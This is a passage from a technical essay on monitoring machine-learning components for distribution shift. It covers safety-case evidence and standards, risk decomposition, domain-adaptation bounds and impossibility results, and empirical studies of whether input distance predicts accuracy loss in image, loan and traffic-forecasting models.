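A distributional distance between clear days and foggy dawns would show only that the photographs differ. With these counts, an operator can estimate the effect on detection. If half the pedestrians now appear on clear days and half in fog at dawn or dusk, the network should find about 45% of them (½ × 0.650 + ½ × 0.250). CUBICS can also combine all the situations into one overall estimate. For pedestrians, this estimate is 0.653, the same as the simple total, but its uncertainty is 21 times as large because it accounts for how little evidence there is for the rarer situations.

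Herd and colleagues treat the foggy dawns mainly as a reason to collect more data or to restrict use of the network. The counts arguably support a stronger conclusion, that the network finds fewer than 65% of pedestrians in fog. If it found 65%, the chance of it finding five or fewer out of 22 would be less than one in 10,000. The main doubt is whether the 22 pedestrians came from only a few photographs, which would make them much weaker evidence than 22 separate trials.

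Like the outcome monitors, CUBICS needs labels. It also never discounts old results, so a long record can hide a recent failure, as with the running risk. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations into a hierarchy and giving old evidence less weight, but haven't yet built either into the method.

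### What standards ask of monitoring

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, comes closest to the evidence view. According to Herd and Heinemann, it counts a safety argument as valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is valid. It also introduced safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim. If a measurement breaches its threshold, the claim is in doubt. Some indicators record outcomes, such as accidents or interventions by human drivers. Others give early warning, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, which can be counted without labels. A measure of input shift could presumably serve as an early warning too, if developers tie it to a claim.

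European aviation guidance places more emphasis on inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an operational design domain for the machine-learning component itself. Dario and colleagues report that the agency recommends training data that represent this domain and stresses the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

For road vehicles, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance take their definition of the operational design domain from SAE J3016, an industry document that mainly defines terms. ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard, allows arguments based on a record of successful use, which is evidence about performance. Herd and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't explain how to build such an argument for a machine-learning component whose performance depends on its surroundings.

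### Drift that nobody listed

The inputs can change in a way nobody thought to list, even while every stated condition holds. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. Its operating conditions might specify light, rain and speed but not clothing. CUBICS would put the new pedestrians in the same "clear, daytime" category as the others.

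An input monitor can fill some of these gaps, but only if the shift changes something it measures. In the runway experiment, medium frosted blur raised the network's error rate from 20% to 39%. The OOD monitor rejected 19% of images both with and without the blur, presumably because the blur hardly affected the four properties it measured.

Safety engineers can reply that once someone notices the winter coats, they can revise the safety case by adding clothing to the stated conditions and testing for it. Engineers do learn from experience this way, but the revision comes too late for the first pedestrians in those coats. On this view, an alarm gives engineers reason to doubt the evidence, but without one they know only that the premises they chose to monitor appear to hold.

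### Withdrawing trust without switching off

A monitor that rejected the component's output whenever an input was new would make the component useless. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary test images nearly always fall outside the range spanned by the training images when researchers consider every pixel. Only the training images themselves are therefore certain to count as familiar under a strict standard.

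The safety case has to specify how much novelty it allows. An alarm is false if the premise it concerns still holds, so the evidence view doesn't make every alarm correct by definition. For example, if the safety case covers visibility down to 60 metres, an alarm about visibility at 200 metres is false, even if the car hits something that day for another reason. A premise such as "the images resemble the training images" is much less useful, because nobody can say what would make an alarm about it false.

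A component may still be usable after one claim about it loses its support. If the cone detector's test result no longer applies, the car might slow down, rely more on its other sensors or ask the driver to pay attention, as long as the safety case already covers those options. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations, which would prevent the system from switching back and forth. The wait must still be short enough for the response to work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that detecting an anomaly is no use once it is too late to intervene safely.

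A loss of evidence is also often easier to repair than a loss of accuracy, because the engineer may not need to change the component. Under Herd and Heinemann's formula, 198 labelled cones from the new conditions would reduce uncertainty to 0.01, even if she gave the old test no weight. If the network finds enough of the cones, she can add the new conditions to the safety case. If it doesn't, she has evidence of a loss of performance, which the alarm alone could not provide.

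## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot prove

The engineer labels 198 cones to learn whether the network still finds them. She can't learn this from unlabelled images, because risk depends on both the mix of inputs and the network's error rate on each type of input, and without labels she can only observe the mix.

### Two ways for risk to change

Let p(x) and q(x) be the old and new shares of inputs of type x, and let e_P(x) and e_Q(x) be the component's old and new error rates on that type. The old risk is the sum of p(x)·e_P(x) over all types, and the new risk is the sum of q(x)·e_Q(x). Adding and subtracting q(x)·e_P(x) splits the change into two sums:

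R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ (q(x) − p(x))·e_P(x) + Σ q(x)·(e_Q(x) − e_P(x)).

The first sum is the mix effect, which weights the change in mix by the old error rates. The second is the error effect, which weights the change in error rates by the new mix. An operator with separate test results for each input type can estimate the mix effect from unlabelled inputs, but the error effect depends on the correct answers for the new inputs. Lemma A.12 in the CALD work combines the two effects by reweighting input-label pairs.

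Suppose inputs of types A and B are equally common at first, and the component gets 2% of A and 10% of B wrong. The table shows what happens when the mix changes, when B becomes harder, and when both happen.

| Change | Mix of A and B | Errors on A and B | Total variation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50/50 | 2%, 10% | 0 | 6.0% |
| More A | 90/10 | 2%, 10% | 0.4 | 2.8% |
| More B | 10/90 | 2%, 10% | 0.4 | 9.2% |
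| B becomes harder | 50/50 | 2%, 40% | 0 | 21.0% |
| More A, and B becomes harder | 90/10 | 2%, 40% | 0.4 | 5.8% |

At a distance of 0.4, risk falls in one row of the table and rises in another, so a shift in the inputs is not sufficient for harm. It isn't necessary either, since the largest rise occurs at a distance of zero. In the last row, a mix effect of −3.2 points and an error effect of +3 points nearly cancel each other.

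The split also depends on how finely the operator divides the inputs. Suppose half the type B images are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 20% error rate. If only the hard ones keep arriving, the error rate on B doubles from 10% to 20%, although no image's correct label has changed. An operator who counts only A and B will miss this, but one who counts easy and hard images separately will see a change in mix. At the finest level, each type is a single input. A fixed component always gives the same answer to that input, so its error rate on it can change only through concept shift.

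Larger shifts can also be less harmful than smaller ones. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated a forecaster that predicts y from x. At first both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of ½, so the best forecast of y is x/2. When both means move to 2, that forecast is too low by 1 on average, and a monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes finds overwhelming evidence of a change, with a score above 10²⁵⁵. When the mean of x moves to 20 and the mean of y to 10, the old and new data form two separate clusters, but x/2 is still the best forecast. The monitor raises no alarm, and the forecaster's prediction intervals remain valid and no wider than before. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this blindness but acknowledges that the predictions are unharmed. The monitor's response is correct for an operator who only wants to know whether the forecasts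 still work.

### What a distance can prove

Under covariate shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, so the error effect is zero. The change in risk then has a limit:

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ total variation × (highest error rate − lowest error rate).

A total variation of 0.4 means that 40% of the probability has moved between types. In the worst case, all of it moved from the type with the lowest error rate to the type with the highest. These rates differ by 8 points in the example, so the overall error rate can rise by at most 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points, which is the rise from 6% to 9.2%. If covariate shift is the right assumption, an operator who can tolerate a rise of four points can therefore rule out harm without any new labels. If the model is invariant to the change, so that it errs equally often on every type, the difference is zero and no change in the mix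 affects the overall error rate.

This result gives more support for inferring reliability from the absence of an alarm than for inferring unreliability from an alarm. A small distance puts a low limit on the harm, but a large distance only raises that limit and does not show that any harm occurred. To show that a covariate shift has done harm, the operator has to calculate the mix effect from the error rates. For the shift to 90/10, the mix effect is 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.2 points. This calculation needs no more information than the limit does, and it also gives the direction of the change.

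Neither calculation works for inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose the new mix is 30% A, 30% B and 40% of a new type, C. Total variation is again 0.4. Types A and B contribute 3.6 points to the risk, but the error rate on C could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total could be from 3.6% to 43.6%. The covariate shift assumption doesn't help, because there is no old error rate on C to carry over. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) offers a bound that accounts for this problem by measuring how far the old and new data fail to overlap.

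### A bound with a term nobody can observe

Few components have inputs that fall neatly into two types. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) covers the general case for classifiers with two possible answers. In its first bound, the new error rate is at most the old one, plus twice the total variation, plus the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. For the shift to 90/10, this gives 6% + 80% = 86%, but the true error rate is 2.8%. The bound is so loose partly because it doesn't use the known error rates on A and B.

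Total variation is also impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Two batches of X-rays from the same hospital probably have no image in common, so comparing them directly would give a total variation of 1 even if nothing had changed.

Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace total variation with a divergence that depends on a chosen class of models, such as all straight-line classifiers. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The divergence, d, is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair can produce. For a model f in the class, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

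R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½·d + 4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

Here d is the divergence between two unlabelled samples of m inputs each. The square-root term allows for sampling error and grows with v, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the model class is. The last term, λ, is the lowest value that any single model in the class can achieve for the sum of its errors on the old and new distributions.

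The sampling term is large in practice. For a classifier that compares one number with a threshold, v is 1, and the term is still 19 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each source. For a linear classifier with 64 features, v is 65 and the same number of inputs gives a term above 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a million inputs from each source, the term for the linear classifier is still 17 points.

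More data would eventually shrink that term, but nobody can calculate λ without labels for the new inputs. When B becomes harder and the mix stays the same, d is zero and the error rate is 21%. Sampling error aside, the bound is then 6% + λ, so λ must be at least 15%. An operator who doesn't know λ can't conclude anything from d being zero.

Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case. A small λ is plausible in their example of a spam filter built for one group of email users and adapted for another, since people generally agree on what counts as spam, but it would be a poor assumption for a lender entering a recession.

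### Why covariate shift is a weak assumption

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method can avoid these terms in general. It considers a learner with labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and three assumptions that might help: a small divergence between the inputs, a single model that does well on both datasets (a small λ), and covariate shift. Covariate shift can't replace either of the others, because if the divergence is large or no good joint model exists, every learner fails on some problems that satisfy the remaining assumptions.

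A version of their simplest example uses 2,000 evenly spaced numbers. Every second number, starting with the first, is in the new data, where the correct answer is always "yes". The rest are in the old data, where the correct answer is always "no". A classifier that always answers "no" is right on all the old data and wrong on all the new data, yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two datasets is only 0.001. Covariate shift holds because no number appears in both datasets, so no number's correct answer has changed.

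In this example, half the divergence for threshold classifiers is 0.001 and λ is 0.999, so the bound correctly allows an error rate of 100%. With a class that can label every number separately, λ falls to zero but half the divergence rises to 1, so the bound still allows an error rate of 100%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that a meaningful bound needs one term for the difference in inputs and another for the difference in labelling.

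The XOR problem shows the opposite failure, in which a good joint model exists but the old and new inputs are too far apart for the old labels to identify it.

The covariate shift assumption is also hard to test when no input occurs in both samples. As *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* points out, any set of labels is then consistent with the assumption. It can be tested only by grouping the inputs or by assuming that similar inputs have similar labels.

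These theorems describe the worst case, and unlabelled data can still help a learner. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, nearly all of those samples can be unlabelled.

### The same inputs with different error rates

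The impossibility theorems are about training a good model, while an operator wants to know the error rate of a model she already has. Garg and colleagues prove that estimating this error rate is generally no easier. Labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if further assumptions fully specify the new P(Y|X). Anyone who knew that distribution could also work out the best possible classifier.

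The clinic from the flu example shows why. When 10% of its patients have flu, 26% of them cough. Suppose the clinic uses software that predicts flu using only whether a patient coughs. The most accurate prediction is "no flu" for everyone, which is wrong 10% of the time. Later, half the patients cough. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Reason for the extra coughing | What stays the same | New error rate |
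|---|---|---|
| Another clinic sends over patients because they cough | 31% of coughing patients and 3% of the others have flu | 17% |
| Flu season begins | 80% of people with flu and 20% of people without it cough | 50% |
| Smoke from a wildfire makes people cough | 10% of patients have flu | 10% |

The referrals are a covariate shift and the flu season is a label shift. The smoke is neither, because a cough is now weaker evidence of flu and people without flu cough more often. The software's inputs are the same in all three cases, so collecting more of them won't show which one occurred. Garg and colleagues give a similar proof with two overlapping bell curves, and conclude that any method that estimates accuracy correctly under covariate shift must get it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

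Judging the accuracy of a particular classifier may take less information. For software that always answers "no flu", the overall flu rate is enough. But the clinic can't work out that rate from the coughs either unless it knows what is causing them.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the argument to components that output a set of possible labels instead of one. For example, a diagnostic component might guarantee that each disease is in the set for 90% of the patients who have it. With only old labels and new inputs, a developer can't rule out that a disease has started to appear among kinds of patients who never used to have it. To maintain the guarantee in that case, the component must list the disease for many of those patients, and these extra labels are useless if the disease hasn't appeared among them.

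### Importance weighting

Once the clinic settles on an explanation, it can estimate the new error rate from its old labels. It can do this with importance weighting, which counts each old case more if similar cases have become more common and less if they have become rarer.

Under covariate shift, each input's weight is its new share divided by its old share. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 labelled patients from before the shift, of whom 260 coughed. Each patient who coughed gets a weight of 0.50/0.26 = 1.92, and each of the others 0.50/0.74 = 0.68. The software was wrong about the 100 patients with flu, 80 of whom coughed. The weighted number of errors is 80 × 1.92 + 20 × 0.68 ≈ 167, an error rate of 17%.

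Under label shift, the weight is an answer's new share divided by its old share, so the clinic first needs the new flu rate, π. Solving 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5 gives π = 0.5. Each flu patient then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so 100 errors count as 500, or 50%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this kind of estimate also works when the frequency of the answers changes differently across groups of people, provided the component's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same within each group.

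Both versions require overlap between the old and new inputs. If a type of input never occurred in the old data, there are no labelled cases to reweight, and if it was rare, the estimate is unstable. For example, if a type rises from 1% of inputs to 50%, only about ten of 1,000 old cases are of that type, and each now counts 50 times. By a standard formula, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted cases.

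*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that two tasks can look identical in the available data even though retraining the component on reweighted data greatly improves it for one and ruins it for the other.

Estimating the new risk requires further assumptions when the old data lack some labels, as when a lender has outcomes only for approved applicants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how to make this estimate after the inputs have shifted, using assumptions that are standard in causal inference. For a lender, they would typically mean that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features default equally often, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score violates the second assumption.

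### Concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged

If only P(Y|X) changes, any quantity computed from the inputs alone has the same distribution as before. This includes a fixed component's outputs and confidence, because both are functions of the inputs. Hinder and colleagues define both kinds of shift in terms of time. The inputs have shifted if their distribution depends on when they arrived, and P(Y|X) has shifted if the labels still depend on time once the inputs are known. Testing for the second kind of dependence requires labels.

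Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. A simple model for predicting loan default, trained on loans from 2008, scored the loans of the next ten years. Four monitors tracked feature PSI, score PSI, prediction uncertainty, and the distribution of prediction confidence.

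In one test, Solozobov left the features unchanged but reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, rising from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. Randomly reversing a quarter of the outcomes would raise a model's error rate from 16% to 33%. None of the four readings changed in any year. The paper acknowledges that they couldn't have, since no monitor used the outcomes. The test confirms that the software works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence for the theory.

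Solozobov added the same noise to three features in two tests, and in one of them also reversed up to 20% of the outcomes. The monitors' readings were identical in both tests, so an operator who detected the noise would have had no sign of the reversed outcomes, which were the worse problem. Without any artificial changes, the feature PSI was above 0.5, twice the usual limit, in every year from 2009, and all four monitors were over their thresholds from 2012. In 2013, the added noise lowered two of the four readings. An operator who had only these readings could not have distinguished the noise from ten years of ordinary change in the loan market.

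In Hallberg Szabadváry's result, the inputs changed a lot while their relation to the outcome stayed the same. Solozobov mistakenly cites it as a formal example of the opposite case, concept shift with unchanged inputs.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, turns the point into a limit on detection. The paper concerns software that ranks up to 100 American stocks by expected return. A second model estimates how far wrong each stock's rank is likely to be, and an investor might hope to average those estimates to find out when the whole ranking has stopped working. Sanderink proves that any monitor that uses only such estimates has a balanced accuracy of at most

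½(1 + total variation between the inputs in the two market conditions).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's success rates in good and bad conditions. Its upper limit comes from the formula for the old-against-new classifier, applied to a whole day's stocks at once. At a total variation of 0.4, no such monitor can exceed 0.70. At zero, the limit is 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and adding stocks or days does not raise it. The total variation must be measured across the stocks jointly, because a monitor may be able to detect that the stocks have begun to move together even if each stock's features look the same as before.

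Sanderink doesn't claim that the zero case is new, and tests it on photographs as well as stocks. With 10,000 photographs, the average estimated error separated conditions well when the images had deteriorated (AUROC 0.955). When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, again by construction.

On the stocks, averages of this kind scored only about 0.55 at identifying bad days. This fits the theory but doesn't show that concept shift was the cause, because averages over related stocks are also noisy. If the estimates for 84 stocks have an average correlation of 0.2, their mean has about 21% of the variance of a single estimate, and adding more stocks could not reduce that below 20%. A monitor that used past ranking results did better, at 0.72. Both scores come from simulated trading on historical data, and the ranking model itself failed its acceptance test in the final period.

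### Assumptions that would license the inference

An operator can check overlap from the inputs alone by counting how many recent inputs belong to types that are rare or absent in the reference data. The classifier that separates old inputs from new ones can help find these inputs, because it will give any input with no old counterpart a probability near 1 of being new. Both checks cover only the measured features. If a type has too few old labels, the operator needs new ones to estimate the component's error rate on that type.

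She also needs an error rate for each type, which she can get by breaking down the original test results. The types must be fine enough that the mix within each one is unlikely to change. She can check whether such a change would matter by splitting a type further, for instance by hospital or age. If the parts have similar error rates, a change in the mix won't matter much.

Unlabelled inputs can refute the assumption of label shift but not confirm it. In the flu example, label shift implies that between 20% and 80% of patients cough, whatever the flu rate. If 90% cough, something other than the flu rate has changed. If 50% cough, the clinic needs to test some patients for flu to see whether people with and without it still cough as often as they did.

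To check that P(Y|X) is stable, the operator has to label recent inputs of each type. Fifty labelled inputs of type B are enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% (about five errors) from one of 40% (about 20), but she needs about 250 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. Knowing how the data arose also helps. If referrals depend only on coughing, that supports the assumption of covariate shift, while a new diagnostic rule contradicts it.

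Labels for a random sample of recent inputs would also give her the current risk directly. But error rates for each type remain useful as long as they hold. If she has just confirmed rates of 2% and 10%, and the mix moves to 70/30 next week, she can calculate the new risk as 4.4% without more labels.

The Ben-David bound is useful only when λ, the lowest combined error that any one model in the class can achieve on the old and new data, is small. An engineer can check this by training one model on labelled old and new data together and testing it on held-out cases from both. If the model does well on both, λ is small for that class. If it does badly, λ may be large, or the training may have failed to find the best model.

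Operators who treat the absence of an alarm as proof of reliability also assume that whatever changes the correct answers will change the inputs. A recession, for example, might lower applicants' incomes as well as their chances of repaying. A lender can test this assumption by finding past periods in which defaults rose beyond its tolerance and checking whether the input monitor would have raised an alarm in time. Most lenders will have few such periods. Even if the monitor caught all of ten independent failures, it could still miss up to 26% of similar failures, at 95% confidence, and the next failure may have a different cause.

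## Whether larger shifts go with larger losses of accuracy

In the example with types A and B, the same distance could accompany a rise or a fall in risk, depending on which type became more common, so distance alone can't prove harm. But if most real shifts made the harder type more common, a large distance would still be a useful sign of trouble. The SafeML developers claimed that accuracy falls as distance rises without testing this on new populations, but other groups have tested it.

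### A strong correlation on altered images

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, trained one network on handwritten digits and another on photographs of 12 kinds of object. They then built 3,000 test sets of digits and 1,600 of photographs. They made each set by pasting the objects from labelled images onto new backgrounds and applying three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The objects stayed the same, so the original labels still applied and Deng and Zheng could calculate the network's accuracy on every set.

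They measured the Fréchet distance between the training images and each set, using features from the network's next-to-last layer. The Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (the same ranking), was about −0.91 for both networks. This is the best evidence for the view that a larger distance is a warning sign of lower accuracy.

Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy from distance, and tried it on five real datasets.

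| Real dataset | Accuracy predicted from distance | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| PASCAL (photographs) | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 79.8% | 93.4% |

The line slopes downwards, so a lower predicted accuracy means a greater distance. Of the three photograph datasets, Caltech was the furthest from the training data and PASCAL the closest, yet the network did best on Caltech and worst on PASCAL. Three datasets would fall in exactly the wrong order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence on its own, but Deng and Zheng have a plausible explanation. Caltech's photographs show a prominent object against a simple background, which makes them easy to classify and also very unlike the training photographs.

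A second predictor, a small neural network, did better, predicting 89.4% for Caltech. Its inputs were the averages and spreads of the features as well as the distance. Deng and Zheng suggest that it had learned to recognise simple backgrounds and give the distance less weight in those cases. A single distance can't support that kind of correction, because it measures the size of the shift but not its direction.

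Another measure besides distance also follows accuracy closely on artificial sets. In *CAME*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify images and also to pick out an altered copy of an image from among other images. Across four image collections, accuracy on the two tasks had a linear correlation of 0.90 to 0.96. Their method needs no training data once the network is in use.

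### Forecasting across thirty datasets

In *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar relation in forecasting. They took 30 collections of time series, including electricity use, road traffic and web page visits, and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1. From each collection they drew 20,000 stretches of 48 time steps and fitted a normal distribution to them. They measured the distance between two collections as the Wasserstein distance between the fitted distributions, which has the same formula as the Fréchet distance. They then trained two forecasting networks, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, from scratch on one collection at a time and tested them on all 30.

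The correlation between distance and forecasting loss was above 0.60 for two training collections, one of traffic and one of electricity use. Chen and colleagues present these two as representative, but they also found negative correlations for other training collections, including one of hourly Uber trips. If the 0.60 figure is an ordinary linear correlation, distance accounts for about 36% of the variation in loss.

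Some of that may have little to do with shift. Some series are hard for any model to forecast, and collections of such series may also lie far from the traffic and electricity data. Chen and colleagues repeated the test after briefly retraining each network on each test collection. If unfamiliarity had caused the extra loss, this retraining should have weakened the link between loss and distance, but they still report a strong correlation. This could be because networks gain more from retraining when they start from similar data, but the simpler explanation is that the distant collections were harder to forecast.

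### From artificial shifts to natural ones

An operator has to predict accuracy on a new kind of data from the kinds she has already seen, before she can find out whether distance and accuracy are correlated. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of prediction with 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

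For each network and each measure of shift, they fitted a straight line relating the measure to the loss of accuracy on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, fog, snow and heavy compression. They then used the line to predict accuracy under shifts not used in the fitting. One test used other artificial corruptions, mostly blurs. The other used six natural datasets, which differed from ImageNet because of how people had collected the images. Three were newer collections of similar photographs, and the other three contained video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

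Their own measure is the *difference of confidences*:

difference of confidences = average confidence on reference data − average confidence on new data.

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on reference data, with an average confidence of 88%, and its average confidence falls to 76% on new data. Average confidence alone would predict an accuracy of 76%. The simplest version of the method subtracts the difference of confidences, 12 points, from the known accuracy and predicts 68%. This is correct if the classifier is still overconfident by eight points. The main version uses the fitted line to convert the fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy, so it can also allow for overconfidence that grows with the shift.

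The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Method | New artificial shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Old-against-new classifier | 0.042 | 0.207 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| MMD | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| Average confidence | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.039 | 0.050 |

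Fréchet distance equalled the best method on artificial shifts. On natural shifts, its error was nearly three times as large, and it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. Its error was still half that of assuming no change, so it contained some information about accuracy.

Guillory and colleagues found that, on the natural datasets, the old-against-new classifier's correlation with the true losses of accuracy was among the highest of any measure. Its predictions of those losses were still among the worst, because they relied on a line fitted to corrupted photographs, which was wrong for natural ones. A correlation calculated afterwards therefore doesn't show that an operator could have used the measure to predict losses in advance.

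Distance probably tracks error well on artificial corruptions because each corruption has a strength setting. Adding more noise moves the images further from the originals and makes them harder to classify, so distance and error rise together. But sketches differ from photographs in many ways at once, and some of those differences may reduce a network's accuracy while others have no effect.

Adding noise, fog or blur to old test images can show that a monitor is bad, but the test is too easy to show that one is good. If Guillory and colleagues had tested only artificial shifts, Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences would have seemed about equally good. A developer needs labeled data from at least a few natural shifts that nobody used to tune the monitor.

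Guillory and colleagues raise the possibility that distance would work if it were fitted to natural shifts, but they never fitted a method on some of the six natural datasets and tested it on the rest. When they reversed the main experiment, fitting on natural shifts and testing on artificial ones, Fréchet distance did better than the difference of confidences, with errors of 0.045 to 0.056 compared with 0.070 to 0.096.

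The difference of confidences also failed badly on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy fell by 87 points on average. The difference of confidences misestimated this drop by 39 points, and the distances misestimated it by about 70 or more. The networks made these errors with high confidence, and ATC also fails on such errors. The 12 networks are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over to recent pretrained models.

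### Equal distances and unequal accuracy

Even among artificial corruptions, distance can be a poor guide to accuracy when the corruptions are of different types. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted versions, CIFAR-10-C. Two of the corrupted sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but the network was right on 61% of one and 47% of the other. Another pair had MMDs of 87.63 and 88.35, with accuracies of 67% and 48%.

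They picked these pairs to make a point, and such pairs can occur even when the overall correlation is strong. Suppose accuracy varies across test sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its linear correlation with distance is −0.91. Among sets at the same distance, accuracy still varies with a standard deviation of about eight points, so a gap of 14 points between two of them is not unusual. Even a correlation this strong can be too loose for an operator with a tolerance of five points.

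Xie and colleagues propose a score that measures how far apart the network's predicted classes lie in its feature space, using only the new data. On CIFAR-10-C, this score accounted for 97% of the variation in accuracy. They tested it mainly on artificial corruptions, so the result warrants the same caution as the others.

There is less evidence on tabular data, such as loan and hospital records. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which the scores of shift detectors predicted accuracy on tables poorly. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports that, across 15 tasks, the loss of performance was strongly related to the change in how often each label occurred, which an operator can't observe without labels for the new data.

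Error can also fall over time as the shift grows. *TabReD* (2024) uses disagreement among several small neural networks as a proxy for the size of the shift. On an insurance dataset and a housing dataset, disagreement and error both grew over time. On a dataset of loan defaults, the models seemed to improve as the shift grew. The proposed reason is that outcomes can become less noisy, and so easier to predict. A model trained on the newer data would have done better still. The old model could therefore stay within a fixed limit on the error rate while still costing a lender money compared with a newer model.

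### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi and colleagues examined the situation closest to an operator's, in which one model receives one kind of data under ordinary changes in conditions. They used two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which predict a new series from its recent history without further training. The data came from 1,248 road sensors in three networks. Sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area recorded speeds every five minutes, and those in San Diego counted vehicles every 15 minutes. Each forecast covered the next 12 readings.

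For each network, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in a different location. They measured each shift as the Wasserstein-1 distance between the raw readings. The last two columns give the change in average absolute error.

| Network and shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
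| Los Angeles, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles, other location | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area, other location | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego, other location | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

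Distances are in miles per hour for the first two networks and vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a network. In every network, the error fell most under the shift with the largest distance. The worst failure over time, San Diego weekends, had the smallest distance of the three San Diego shifts, so an operator who investigated the largest distances first would have reached it last.

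Chronos-2's weekend failure came almost entirely from Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher than on weekdays. On Sundays it was only 2% higher. This may be because the model's input covers only the previous 128 hours. At noon on a Saturday, that window starts early on Monday and includes no earlier weekend, but by Sunday it includes a full Saturday. On San Diego weekends, a simple average of past readings beat both pretrained models, and networks that had weekends in their training data did much better than either.

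### Why a forecaster can ignore what a distance counts

Bishi and colleagues explain how a distance can grow without any effect on a forecaster's error. Many pretrained forecasters first standardise the history they receive: they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. They make the forecast on this standard scale and then convert it back. In symbols, if x is the history, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation, the forecast is

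f(x) = s(x)·g(z) + m(x), where z = (x − m(x))/s(x)

and g is whatever the network does on the standard scale. Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The proof has three steps:

1. The new mean is a·m(x) + b and the new standard deviation is a·s(x).
2. The standardised history is (ax + b − a·m(x) − b)/(a·s(x)) = (x − m(x))/s(x) = z, exactly as before, so g(z) is also the same.
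3. Converting back gives f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g(z) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b.

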